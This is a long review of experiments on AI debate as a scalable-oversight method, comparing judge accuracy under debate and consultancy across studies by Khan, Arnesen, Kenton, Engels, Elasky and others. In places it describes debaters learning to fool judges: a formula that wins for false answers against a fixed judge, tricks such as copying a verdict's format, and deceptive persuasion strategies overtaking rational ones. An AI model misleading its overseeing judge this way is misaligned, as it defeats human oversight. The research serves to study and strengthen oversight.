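Khan and colleagues got language models to argue well enough for debate to beat consultancy. Their debates had three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time. Debaters had a limit of 150 words per argument, and consultants had 300. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo used best-of-N sampling, with each argument chosen from 16 drafts. Twenty-one people gave 953 judgements on 47 questions, and models judged the same kinds of transcript.

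The table compares their results with those of Michael and colleagues, in per cent correct. It also includes *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small replication by Fleming that used GPT-4-Turbo in every role.

| Experiment | Judge without help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people judging people | about 50 | 74 | 84 | 92.5 (estimate) |
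| Michael and colleagues, people judging GPT-4 | about 50 | 80 | 78 | 92.5 (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, people judging GPT-4-Turbo | 60 | 78 | 88 | at least 89 (from QuALITY's own readers) |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |
| Fleming, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | 40 | 65 | 82.5 | 85 |

Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy with human judges matches what Michael and colleagues found with human debaters. Letting judges question the debaters did not change accuracy. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions should let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still in doubt. More confident verdicts were again more accurate. When the researchers discarded verdicts below 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%.

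They also pooled several people's verdicts on each question, giving more weight to confident ones. With six judges, accuracy in debates reached 95% to 98%, which leaves only one or two of the 47 questions where the wrong answer had more support. This is the best evidence in these experiments for the prediction that truth should win on each question and not merely on average. But it applies only to the opponent they used, a model whose earlier training had encouraged honesty and may have made it argue less forcefully for wrong answers.

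### Accuracy and persuasiveness

To test what happens as debaters get better at winning, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying strength from four language models. Some used best-of-N, in which the debater wrote several drafts and used the one with the highest score. GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, scored each draft by how likely it was to choose that debater's answer, given a stock reply from the opponent. Other debaters used critique and refinement. A second model that had read the story wrote several criticisms of a draft, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote the draft. For the same number of model calls, best-of-N produced more persuasive debaters, although the gains levelled off at about 16 drafts.

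Each debater played four matches against others, enough for the researchers to calculate Elo ratings from the win rates. They then had every debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 different questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. This was true of all three judge models, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and accuracy was highest with GPT-4-Turbo. Debaters were also more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their rating.

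The trend was the opposite for consultants. As best-of-N sampling made them more persuasive, those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, and the judge became less accurate.

Some details complicate the upward slope in debate. The underlying language model affected a debater's rating more than best-of-N or critique did, so much of the slope reflects differences between models rather than one model under increasing pressure to win. The slope was also weaker when a different model, GPT-4-Base, chose the drafts. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, picking the best of four drafts raised a debater's rating without significantly improving judge accuracy.

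Khan and colleagues tested whether the trend held with human judges by having people judge two weaker debaters, one based on Claude 2.1 and one on GPT-3.5, each arguing against a copy of itself. As expected, people were less accurate than when they judged GPT-4-Turbo. But their accuracy was very similar for the two weaker debaters, whose ratings differed by 139 points, even though only 62 points separated the better of them from GPT-4-Turbo. People and models are evidently persuaded by somewhat different things, so a rating from model judges is a rough guide to how a debater affects people. Khan and colleagues describe the trend as weak evidence that debate reveals the truth under optimal play.

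### The judge that agreed with everyone

The consultancy figures for the model judge are problematic because, as Arnesen and colleagues point out, the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called the judge "way too exploitable by consultancy".

A judge who agrees with nearly every consultant cannot score well, however they argue, because half of the consultants are defending the wrong answer. If the judge agrees with 90% of all consultants, then even if it believes every honest one, it must also believe 80% of the dishonest ones. It is then right 100% of the time with honest consultants and 20% of the time with dishonest ones, for an average of 60%. In general, once agreement passes 50%, the highest possible accuracy is 150% minus the rate of agreement.

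Part of the downward slope is therefore arithmetic, because Khan and colleagues measured a consultant's skill by how often the judge agreed with it, and more agreement lowers the highest accuracy the judge can reach. They included the end point of 50% accuracy at total agreement when they drew a line through their results. Debate has no such limit, because the two debaters argue for opposing answers and even a judge who is eager to please can agree with only one of them.

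The criticism applies mostly to the model judge, which was right in 54% of consultancies and did 22 percentage points better with debate. Human judges were right in 78% of consultancies and still did ten points better with debate. I think the benefit of having an opponent is closer to ten points than to 22.

Arnesen and colleagues later fine-tuned a judge on human verdicts to make it less gullible. With that judge, the consultants' skill had no clear effect on accuracy.

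In Fleming's replication, the judge was also gullible, even though the arguments were not optimised. He ran Khan and colleagues' published code on 40 questions, with one draft per argument, for about $60. The judge was right 97.5% of the time when a consultant defended the correct answer and 32.5% when one defended the wrong answer, so it agreed with the consultant in 82.5% of cases. (His table gives an average accuracy of 57.5%, but the two figures average to 65%.) With debate, the judge was right 82.5% of the time. The replication supports the finding that debate beats both consultancy and guessing on these questions. It does not test how accuracy changes with debater strength, since all the debaters were equally strong, and with 40 questions each figure has a standard error of around six points.

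### What verified quotations do

In Khan and colleagues' debates, software checked quotations against the source text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It marked exact matches as trustworthy and all other quotations as untrustworthy, although model judges sometimes believed the untrustworthy ones anyway.

The theorems assume a judge who is right about the smallest claims, and the quotation check provides something similar. But while the judge in the example of the four numbers settles the dispute by adding 31 and 9, a verified quotation establishes only that certain words are in the story, and the judge still has to decide what they mean.

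One question in the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues is about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the false one is that it wants to deliver them to bounty hunters. The writers defending these answers both quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased. The writer defending the false answer treated the line as typical of bounty hunters, while the other took "masters" literally. The best reply to the false answer is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that. A judge who cannot search the story has to notice that the side defending the false answer never quotes a passage mentioning them.

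Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by running debates with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. The model judge did worst with arguments only, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more freely. It did best with quotations only, and adding the debaters' arguments made it less accurate. This is a problem for debate, which is supposed to work through argument.

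In an earlier one-turn study, Parrish and colleagues found that snippets helped judges but arguments did not. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey during Khan and colleagues' trials, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The most common reason human judges reached the wrong verdict in a debate was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, which happened in 67% of these cases. Stronger debaters also used more and longer verified quotations, so better quoting may account for some of the rise in judge accuracy.

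The evidence that rebuttal helped is weaker. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and the weaker judges became less accurate as the debate continued. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiments with trained debaters, judges were 77% accurate with debate and 75% accurate with double consultancy, where neither side sees the other's case.

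Part of the gain from debate probably comes from retrieving relevant evidence. Two debaters search a long text for the judge, and because they want opposite verdicts, each looks for what the other would leave out. This explains why a lone consultant does worse despite quoting more. Michael and colleagues' human consultants showed judges a larger share of the story than their debaters did, but a dishonest consultant could avoid the passage that mattered. Retrieval is useful, but it is a more modest achievement than exposing a flaw in an argument. A fair comparison would be a neutral search tool that finds the most relevant passages for each answer, and none of these experiments included one.

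Retrieval may not fully explain the results of debates between humans, who were better than GPT-4 at answering each other. Nobody ran the quotations-only test on these debates. In 21% of the mistaken verdicts, the honest debater had failed to respond to the opponent, which suggests that a good reply might sometimes have changed the result.

### When the judge can read the story

In all of these comparisons, judges with the full text did at least as well as judges of debates. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% with the story and 76% with a debate, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story. Human judges came much closer. They scored 88% with debates, while QuALITY's readers scored 89% or more, although these were different people. In Fleming's replication, the difference was one question out of 40.

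Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and texts. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters on QuALITY and two other hidden-text tasks, with 128 questions each. One of the other tasks used short articles, and the second used difficult science questions with an article that explained the answer. Debate beat both consultancy and unaided guessing for three of the four judge models. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better with debate than with unaided guessing. All four did best when they could read the article, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that "information is best used directly, even by a weak model".

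This doesn't make debate pointless, because it is meant for cases where the judge has no time to read the source or could not understand it. But the stories in these experiments average only around 7,000 tokens, and the judges could have understood them if the researchers had not hidden the text. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work when the evidence is much larger, such as the published research on a scientific question, or when a model's knowledge comes from its training and there is no passage to quote.

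## Does training debaters to win make judges more accurate?

Two studies trained debaters to win debates on QuALITY, again with hidden text and assigned sides, and checked whether the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. Anthropic found no clear effect in 2023, and Arnesen and colleagues found a small one in 2024.

### Anthropic's attempt

Ansh Radhakrishnan, who wrote up the Anthropic experiment, began with fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 for both the debater and the judge. He trained them on 1,586 questions and tested them on another 500. Each side made one argument without seeing the other's. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so he settled for opening statements that tried to anticipate objections.

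The same model wrote an argument for each answer, and the judge read both. The model was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward for each argument was the judge's raw score for its answer minus the raw score for the other answer, which equals the logarithm of the odds. If the judge gave answer A 80% and answer B 20%, the argument for A received log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and the argument for B received −1.39. Meanwhile, the judge was trained to name the correct answer after reading each pair of arguments.

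The debaters got better at winning, both from training and from best-of-N on top of it. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this work, put the gain at about 100 Elo points, enough to beat the original debater 64% of the time. Judge accuracy rose as well:

| Training steps | Judge with arguments | Judge with the question only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
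| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

A judge who saw no arguments was right two-thirds of the time, so a judge can guess the answers to many of these questions without the story. Seeing the arguments added six percentage points of accuracy at the start of training and almost eleven at the end.

Bowman took this as a sign that the whole system had become better at finding the truth, even though the dishonest debaters had become more effective. But each row of the table pools debaters of every strength, and the rows differ in their judge, which had been trained on the right answers. When Radhakrishnan plotted accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings instead, he saw no strong effect. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to judge debates better, but not that better debaters make judges more accurate.

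Radhakrishnan suspected that the models were not capable enough, and he called the shortage of tasks and data the biggest bottleneck. The single-argument format may also have mattered. In one published transcript, the question is where Dan took Blote, who is looking for a time machine. The right answer is a prison and the false one is a time machine factory. The debater arguing for the factory quoted Blote admiring the "bar-type construction" there, apparently the bars of the cells. The other debater quoted Dan's pun that prison is where they "do time", but the software flagged that quotation as unverified, which a trivial copying error could cause. The judge had been told to trust only verified quotations, and neither debater could explain the pun to it afterwards.

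In a reply to a reader's comment, Radhakrishnan said that in early runs, before he began training the judge alongside the debaters, the debater learned a formula for defending false answers. It first granted that the correct answer might look right at first glance, then said that a closer look supported its own. The judge favoured this formula regardless of the story's content. Training the judge in parallel eliminated the tactic. So judge hacking appeared after a few steps of training against a fixed judge, the kind used in the 2024 study.

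### A judge that is harder to fool

Arnesen and colleagues needed a judge that could withstand a trained debater and give consultancy a fair chance. Plain GPT-4-Turbo agreed with an untrained consultant 72% of the time, and its stated probabilities were overconfident. They fine-tuned it on 851 debate and 760 consultancy transcripts from earlier experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. They trained it to predict the human judge's verdict and confidence, not the correct answer, and the human verdict was wrong in about a tenth of cases.

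The NYU Alignment Research Group tested an earlier version of this judge in a preliminary report from July 2024. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 69% to 74%. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, fell from 0.29 to 0.17. The original judge would have scored better by always answering 50%, which gives 0.25. Two crude tricks each raised the untrained judge's error rate by ten percentage points but did not work on the fine-tuned judge: restating the question with the false answer at the beginning and end of a speech, and ending a speech with a line that copied the format of a verdict.

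### Learning from pairs of speeches

The debaters were copies of a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, that can read a whole story. Arnesen and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 2,574 speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. They then used a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to train it to win. DPO trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other, without a separate reward model.

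To get such pairs from a two-turn debate, they split it into branches. One debater writes two openings, and its opponent writes a single opening that is used in both branches. In each branch, the first debater then writes two versions of its second speech, which makes four complete debates. The judge reads all four. Suppose its final confidence in the first debater's side is 0.9 and 0.7 in the two debates that began with opening y₀, and 0.65 and 0.55 in the two that began with y₁. Each opening's score is the average for its branch, so y₀ scores 0.8 and y₁ scores 0.6. Each second speech's score is the judge's confidence in the one debate it appears in. Every question yields three pairs per side.

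For each pair, the scores r₀ and r₁ set a target, t, for how strongly the model should prefer y₀:

t = σ(γ(r₀ − r₁))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and γ sets how strongly a difference in the judge's confidence affects the target. With γ = 7, the value used for debate, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of 0.80. Scores of 0.61 and 0.60 give 0.52, so the model learns almost nothing from a near tie. Standard DPO would set the target to 1 in both cases.

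The model's own preference, m, depends on how training has changed the probability of each speech:

m = σ(β(log[π(y₀)/ρ(y₀)] − log[π(y₁)/ρ(y₁)]))

In this formula, π(y) is the probability that the model in training would write speech y, and ρ(y) is the probability under a reference model from before this stage. The constant β keeps the model close to the reference. At β = 0.5, the value in the experiment, m reaches 0.80 once training has multiplied the ratio of y₀'s probability to y₁'s by about 16. At β = 1, multiplying the ratio by four would be enough.

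Training then minimises

L = −t log m − (1 − t) log(1 − m) + αs

The first two terms are the cross-entropy, which is smallest when m equals t. The term s is an ordinary imitation loss on the better speech, with a small weight of α = 0.005. It discourages the model from making both speeches less likely. (The paper prints this term as α times the probability of the better speech. Minimising that would make the speech less likely, so the sign is probably an error.) Debaters trained this way beat one trained with standard DPO.

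Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, so no comparison favours the true answer over the false one. The method teaches the model to argue better for whichever side it has.

### A rise of four points

Arnesen and colleagues had several checkpoints from the debater's training debate each other in a round-robin tournament. The Elo ratings imply that the starting model would win 31% of debates against an average checkpoint and the final model 67%. The final model beat the starting model in 82.5% of their debates.

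Each checkpoint then debated a copy of itself on 433 questions that it had not trained on. The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the final debater than with the starting one (p < 10⁻⁶).

Four points on 433 questions is about 17 questions, and a single pass through them would give each accuracy figure a standard error of about two points. The low p-value must therefore come from pooling many debates across checkpoints. It makes sampling noise an unlikely explanation for the trend among these debaters on these questions, but we can't infer from it whether another training run, judge or dataset would show the same trend. A separate model trained for one-turn debates did, which is at least one partial replication.

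Judges' accuracy rose with debater skill on both easy and hard questions (p < 10⁻⁴ for each). The researchers asked the starting debater which answer it would rather defend. They called a question easy if the debater chose the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time, and hard otherwise.

Training consultants brought no such gain. It raised the share of cases in which the judge sided with the consultant from 36% to about 50%, but accuracy under all three forms of consultancy showed no trend that the researchers could distinguish from noise. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, reported a steep decline, but their judge agreed with nearly everything, which limited how accurate it could be. Here, training raised the maximum possible accuracy. A judge that sides with the consultant 36% of the time can be at most 86% accurate, while one that does so half the time could in principle be right every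 time, so the judge had room to improve.

### What the opponent contributes

The three forms of consultancy separate several things that a debate does at once. In single consultancy, the judge hears one side, as in earlier studies. Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's probabilities from two separate sessions on the same question, one for each answer. Suppose a gullible judge is 70% convinced by the consultant for A and 80% convinced by the consultant for B. The judge agrees with both consultants, so is right in only one session. But the two sessions give A probabilities of 70% and 20%, which average to 45%, so the combined judgment favors B. Averaging cancels the judge's general tendency to agree and leaves the difference in evidence. In double consultancy, the judge sees both cases together.

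All three use the same consultants, which trained only to win single consultancies. The table gives accuracy over all checkpoints.

| Format | What it adds | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | – | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Direct comparison | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | An opponent, in training and in the exchange | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

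Seven points of debate's nine-point lead over single consultancy come from the judge hearing both sides and comparing them. Only two depend on the debaters having an opponent. The opponent adds almost nothing on easy questions and nearly four points on hard ones. A larger benefit on hard questions fits the theory, but the researchers don't report a test of whether the difference between easy and hard questions is statistically significant.

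Those last points might come from rebuttal or from what the model learned by training against an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that rebuttal helped. Judges were as accurate after one turn, when neither side had seen the other's case, as after two. In their sample debate about the family travelling through space, both debaters open their second speech with almost the same sentence, dismissing the other side's quotation as a "misinterpretation", so a judge can learn little from the objection.

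The one-turn experiments point to training instead. With one turn each, debate and double consultancy are the same procedure for the judge, which reads two speeches whose writers never interacted. The starting models did equally well, but in the second half of training, every debate checkpoint produced more accurate verdicts than every consultancy checkpoint. The difference was statistically significant except against the last consultancy checkpoint. Competing for the verdict apparently taught the debater to write speeches that help the judge, even when nobody would reply to them.

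The NYU Alignment Research Group's preliminary report had found a less favourable result with one-turn debates. It compared 16 debaters, built from four models with four best-of-N settings each. Judges were more accurate with stronger debaters, but the trend was nearly identical in double consultancy, and overall accuracy was about the same in both (p = 0.38). Most of the debaters differed in their underlying model, training examples or number of drafts, any of which could improve a speech with or without an opponent. The researchers warned that without baselines such as double consultancy, an experiment can produce "positive results that do not actually support the use of debate specifically".

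Arcadia Alignment found contrary evidence with another design. When it used best-of-N on a proposer and a critic, optimising the critic brought no significant gain over only prompting it.

### How the arguments changed

During training, the number of words the debater quoted from the story rose by 96%. The number the consultant quoted fell by 70%, but it varied so much that the trend was barely significant. By the end, 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that such habits hurt a debater who faces an opponent, because an unsupported claim looks weak next to a well-supported one. If repetition works equally well for true and false answers, rewarding it can't make the judge more accurate.

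This fits the results from prompted debaters on the same dataset, where quotations seemed to matter more than argument. A judge who sees nearly twice as much of the story should do better, and the experiment did not hold the amount of quotation fixed. Some or all of the four-point gain could therefore come from better retrieval rather than better rebuttal.

The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge. Its win rates for the different debate checkpoints had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the trained judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what works on one particular judge. The high correlation for debate is good evidence against the simplest form of judge hacking there, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o's verdicts became more accurate.

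The theory predicts that consultants will make more easily disproved claims than debaters do, because an honest opponent should deter debaters from making them. The NYU Alignment Research Group looked for this difference in its one-turn experiments and found no clear evidence of it.

### How much the result supports the theory

The finding is most relevant to the prediction that truth keeps its advantage as both sides become more skilled. When a debater faces a copy of itself, judge accuracy is the share of debates that the truthful side wins, so the rise in accuracy during training means that the truthful side's lead grew. Both sides also had the same model and the same number of speeches, so the truthful side did not win by having more resources.

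But the debater was a small model, and its training was light. The researchers used low-rank adapters, training only a small set of added weights on about 15,000 pairs of speeches. They acknowledge that stronger models might find ways to confuse the judge, such as obfuscated arguments. Julian Michael, who worked on the study, said in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that he expected debate to need the kind of investment that companies now put into RLHF, with many people giving feedback.

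*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) used the same setting but evolved the model's instructions instead of changing its weights. Thirty-five debating strategies from seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception, competed in tournaments, and a language model wrote new variants of the winners for 20 generations. In a run with ten questions, a strategy's Elo rating correlated strongly with judge accuracy (0.89), probably partly because one family of strategies was kept deliberately inept. In a run with 100 questions, rational strategies led for most of the contest, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. Twenty generations are too few to tell whether deception would have stayed ahead, but a short training run could miss a change of this kind.

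The judge in the 2024 study was also unusually well suited to its task. Arnesen and colleagues never trained it on their own debaters' speeches, but it had been trained on human verdicts on the same kind of debate, about the same kind of story. The theory is meant for judges who are weaker than the debaters, but this judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was much more capable than the Llama 3 8B debaters, and its only disadvantage was not having the story. When the NYU Alignment Research Group informally tried weaker models as judges, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, those models did little better than guessing.

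The flat trend in consultancy mildly supports the prediction that persuasion without an opponent does not favour the truth. Training only got the consultants to convince the judge half the time, and nobody trained them further to see whether accuracy would eventually fall.

The theory also requires truth to win on each question, and the published averages can't show whether it did. The truthful side lost about a third of its debates on the hard questions, and it may have lost most of the debates on some of those questions.

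Experiments that assign debaters a side don't test the theory's central prediction, that debaters who are free to choose will move towards correct answers. After the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, an audience member objected to making one party defend what it doesn't believe, and suggested something closer to peer review, where an author makes a sincere claim and a reviewer questions it. Bowman replied that this works for people because we can usually assume they believe what they choose to argue. He did not want to assume that of a language model, and compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. He expected debates on open-ended questions to give models more freedom to choose what they defend.

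The 2024 study asked the starting debater which side it would rather take. The debater chose the correct side 66% of the time, but the study used this result only to sort the questions by difficulty. Asking the fully trained debater the same question would have shown whether learning to win had made the model more likely to choose the correct side.

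## Does debate help when the judge sees everything but is weaker?

Debate is meant for judges like the rater without a physics degree, who can read the whole solution but can't tell whether it is right. Experiments that hide nothing from a weaker judge are closer to that situation than the QuALITY experiments are. They are also closer to the theorems, in which the judge knows the question but lacks the computing power to work out the answer.

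Debate faces a harder test when the judge sees everything. A judge that has never seen the story starts near 50% accuracy, so almost any relevant quotation helps. A judge that sees the whole problem already gets many answers right, and a debater can persuade it to abandon them. Suppose a judge gets 80 out of 100 questions right alone. If debate corrects eight of its 20 mistakes but misleads it on eight of the 80 questions it would have got right, its score stays at 80.

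### Debate against answering alone

Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in 2024. Besides their three hidden-text tasks, they used five text tasks with nothing hidden and one with images, all with two answer options. MMLU covers high school and college subjects, GPQA has very hard science questions, and TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions. In GSM8KQA, the options are two programs for solving a grade-school word problem, one of which computes the right answer and the other a wrong one. PrOntoQA requires deductions from artificial premises, such as whether Fae, who is a cat, is herbivorous. Its false option is a chain of reasoning with some statements negated. MMMU, the image task, has college-level questions.

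Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides over three rounds, choosing the best of four drafts each time. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, as they had been on hidden text. But debate did little better than letting the judge answer alone:

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
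| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image task. Debate and answering alone again did not differ significantly (p = 0.11), and consultancy was significantly worse than both.

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debaters as strong as itself. That leaves one positive result, and with four judges, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about one time in seven. Debate's advantage over consultancy means little here, because a judge could have done about as well by ignoring the debaters.

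The judges may have been poorly prepared to weigh a debate. Developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly, so Kenton and colleagues suspect the task was unfamiliar. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict tended to make it less accurate. The researchers guess that a weak judge then relies on its own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the transcript.

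### When the judge misses the point

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, had given the wrong verdict. Twelve were on PrOntoQA, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to act on it.

The theorems rule this out by assuming that the judge checks the disputed step correctly, but the judge here could not reliably check even one step of a simple deduction.

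The other 12 debates were on TruthfulQA. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two more, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on part of the question. One error was again a lapse in logic, and another depended on facts the judge could not check.

Poor arguments by the honest debater explain only three of the 24 mistakes, one on PrOntoQA and two on TruthfulQA. In the debates between people about stories hidden from the judge, however, nearly half of the mistaken verdicts involved an honest debater leaving out important evidence. More skilful debaters could fix such omissions, but they would help less when the judge hears the right objection and doesn't follow it.

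### When a debater picks its side

Consultancy with assigned sides is a weak baseline, so Kenton and colleagues also re-sorted their transcripts to study cases where the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway. In open consultancy, the consultant defends that answer. In open debate, one debater defends it and the other has to oppose it. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the model's preferred answer was correct 84% of the time.

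Judges in open consultancy tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate they caught many more of the wrong answers, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Overall, on tasks where the judge could see everything, the strongest judge was about as accurate in either format, and the weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

Lower judge accuracy may be acceptable in training. In an example with invented figures for the judge, a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. With consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so it is accurate 83% of the time. With debate, it accepts 85% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy falls to 79%. But a right answer is now 35 percentage points more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one, compared with 15 under consultancy, so training would favour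 correct answers more strongly.

This is an encouraging but indirect sign for debate as a training method. No model was trained on these verdicts, and the debaters did not really choose anything, since the researchers sorted the transcripts afterwards. The second debater also had to oppose the first even when the first was right, as it usually was.

### Stronger debaters help less

When the text was hidden from judges, better debaters made them more accurate. To see whether this holds elsewhere, Kenton and colleagues rated how persuasive five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-four, were in single opening arguments. All five were more persuasive when defending the correct answer. On the hidden-text tasks, higher-rated debaters again led to more accurate verdicts. On text tasks where the judge could see everything, the debaters' ratings were closer together, judge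 accuracy varied less, and the advantage of defending the correct answer did not clearly grow with skill. A judge who can read the problem depends less on the debaters. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the steeper rise in judge accuracy that Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY may not generalise robustly.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) compared 13 models as debaters and as judges. It measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. In the paper's debate game, one model argues both sides over three rounds and another judges. The judge wins if its verdict is correct; otherwise, the debating model wins. A debating model's rating in this game therefore measures how often judges go wrong when it argues, whichever side misled them.

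On TruthfulQA, more capable judges won more often, but the debating model's ability made almost no difference. Engels and colleagues expected the second result because a more capable model is better at both lying and rebutting. They call it promising, since a good judge may stay effective against very persuasive debaters. It is also consistent with judges paying little attention to the debate. More capable models know more of the answers beforehand, and the game does not measure how each judge would have answered without a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* records judges' prior beliefs for this reason.

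Engels and colleagues then fitted lines to the ratings and estimated how well a judge could oversee a model 400 points above it, using intermediate models where those would help. For debate, the estimated success rate is 51.7%, and it falls towards 50%, the rate from guessing, as the gap widens. The judge would therefore learn almost nothing from debate at a 400-point gap. Debate still had the highest estimated rate of the paper's four oversight games, but in the other three a player acting at random almost never wins.

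The 51.7% is a projection to a 400-point gap, but the models in the experiment span only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. Each dataset also contributed only 20 questions. The direction of the trend is more believable than the exact figure, because a judge far enough below the debaters will fail to follow them.

### A critic that checks the answer

By 2026, much stronger models were available. Elasky and colleagues gave them 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require an exactly correct grid. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic says whether it agrees. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge from the same model family decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. No model is told to lie in either format.

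The researchers score judges by macro-F1, which, like the Matthews correlation coefficient, gives little credit to a judge who approves everything. The judge sorts solutions into two classes, correct and incorrect. For each class,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of solutions the judge rightly put in the class, FP the number it wrongly put there, and FN the number it should have put there but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is 0.75 for the correct class and zero for the incorrect one, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

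The table shows how many problems each model solves by itself and how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 over consultancy, in percentage points.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
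| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (not significant) |

Macro-F1 also has a drawback, because it can rise when a judge becomes more sceptical but no better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Suppose again that 60 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who approves 90% of them at random has an expected macro-F1 of about 0.44, while one who approves 60% at random gets about 0.50, though neither has any skill. Consultancy does make judges approve more solutions, so it could lower their macro-F1 even if their ability to spot errors stayed the same.

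The three large gains are still probably real. On those pairings, debate cut wrongful approvals by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while wrongful rejections stayed roughly level. If debate had only made the judge more suspicious, the judge would have rejected more good solutions too. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points.

The size of the gain is less certain. With a simpler judge prompt, debate's gain over consultancy in the first Qwen pairing was only 7.3 points, because the judge did better in consultancy than with the original prompt and about the same in debate. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate. They did not repeat the logic experiments with the simpler prompt, so the gains there might shrink as well.

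### Why two pairings failed

The judge's own ability at the task does not explain why debate helped some judges and not others. Gemini 3 Flash solved an eighth of the puzzles and benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved well over half of its problems and did not. Models were better at checking solutions than at writing them in every pairing, so that does not explain the difference either.

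Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that did match the results. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. They measured this by comparing the macro-F1 of the critic's agree-or-disagree decisions with that of a judge who sees only the problem and the solution. The critic scored clearly higher in the three successful pairings. It scored slightly lower than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points higher in the weaker Qwen pairing, so those judges had little or nothing to gain from the critic.

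For debate to help, the judge must also check what the critic says. The researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the successful pairings, it had at least 88% of the time, in both full debate and full consultancy. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. Once a critic had spoken, these judges were more inclined to summarise the two positions than to test them.

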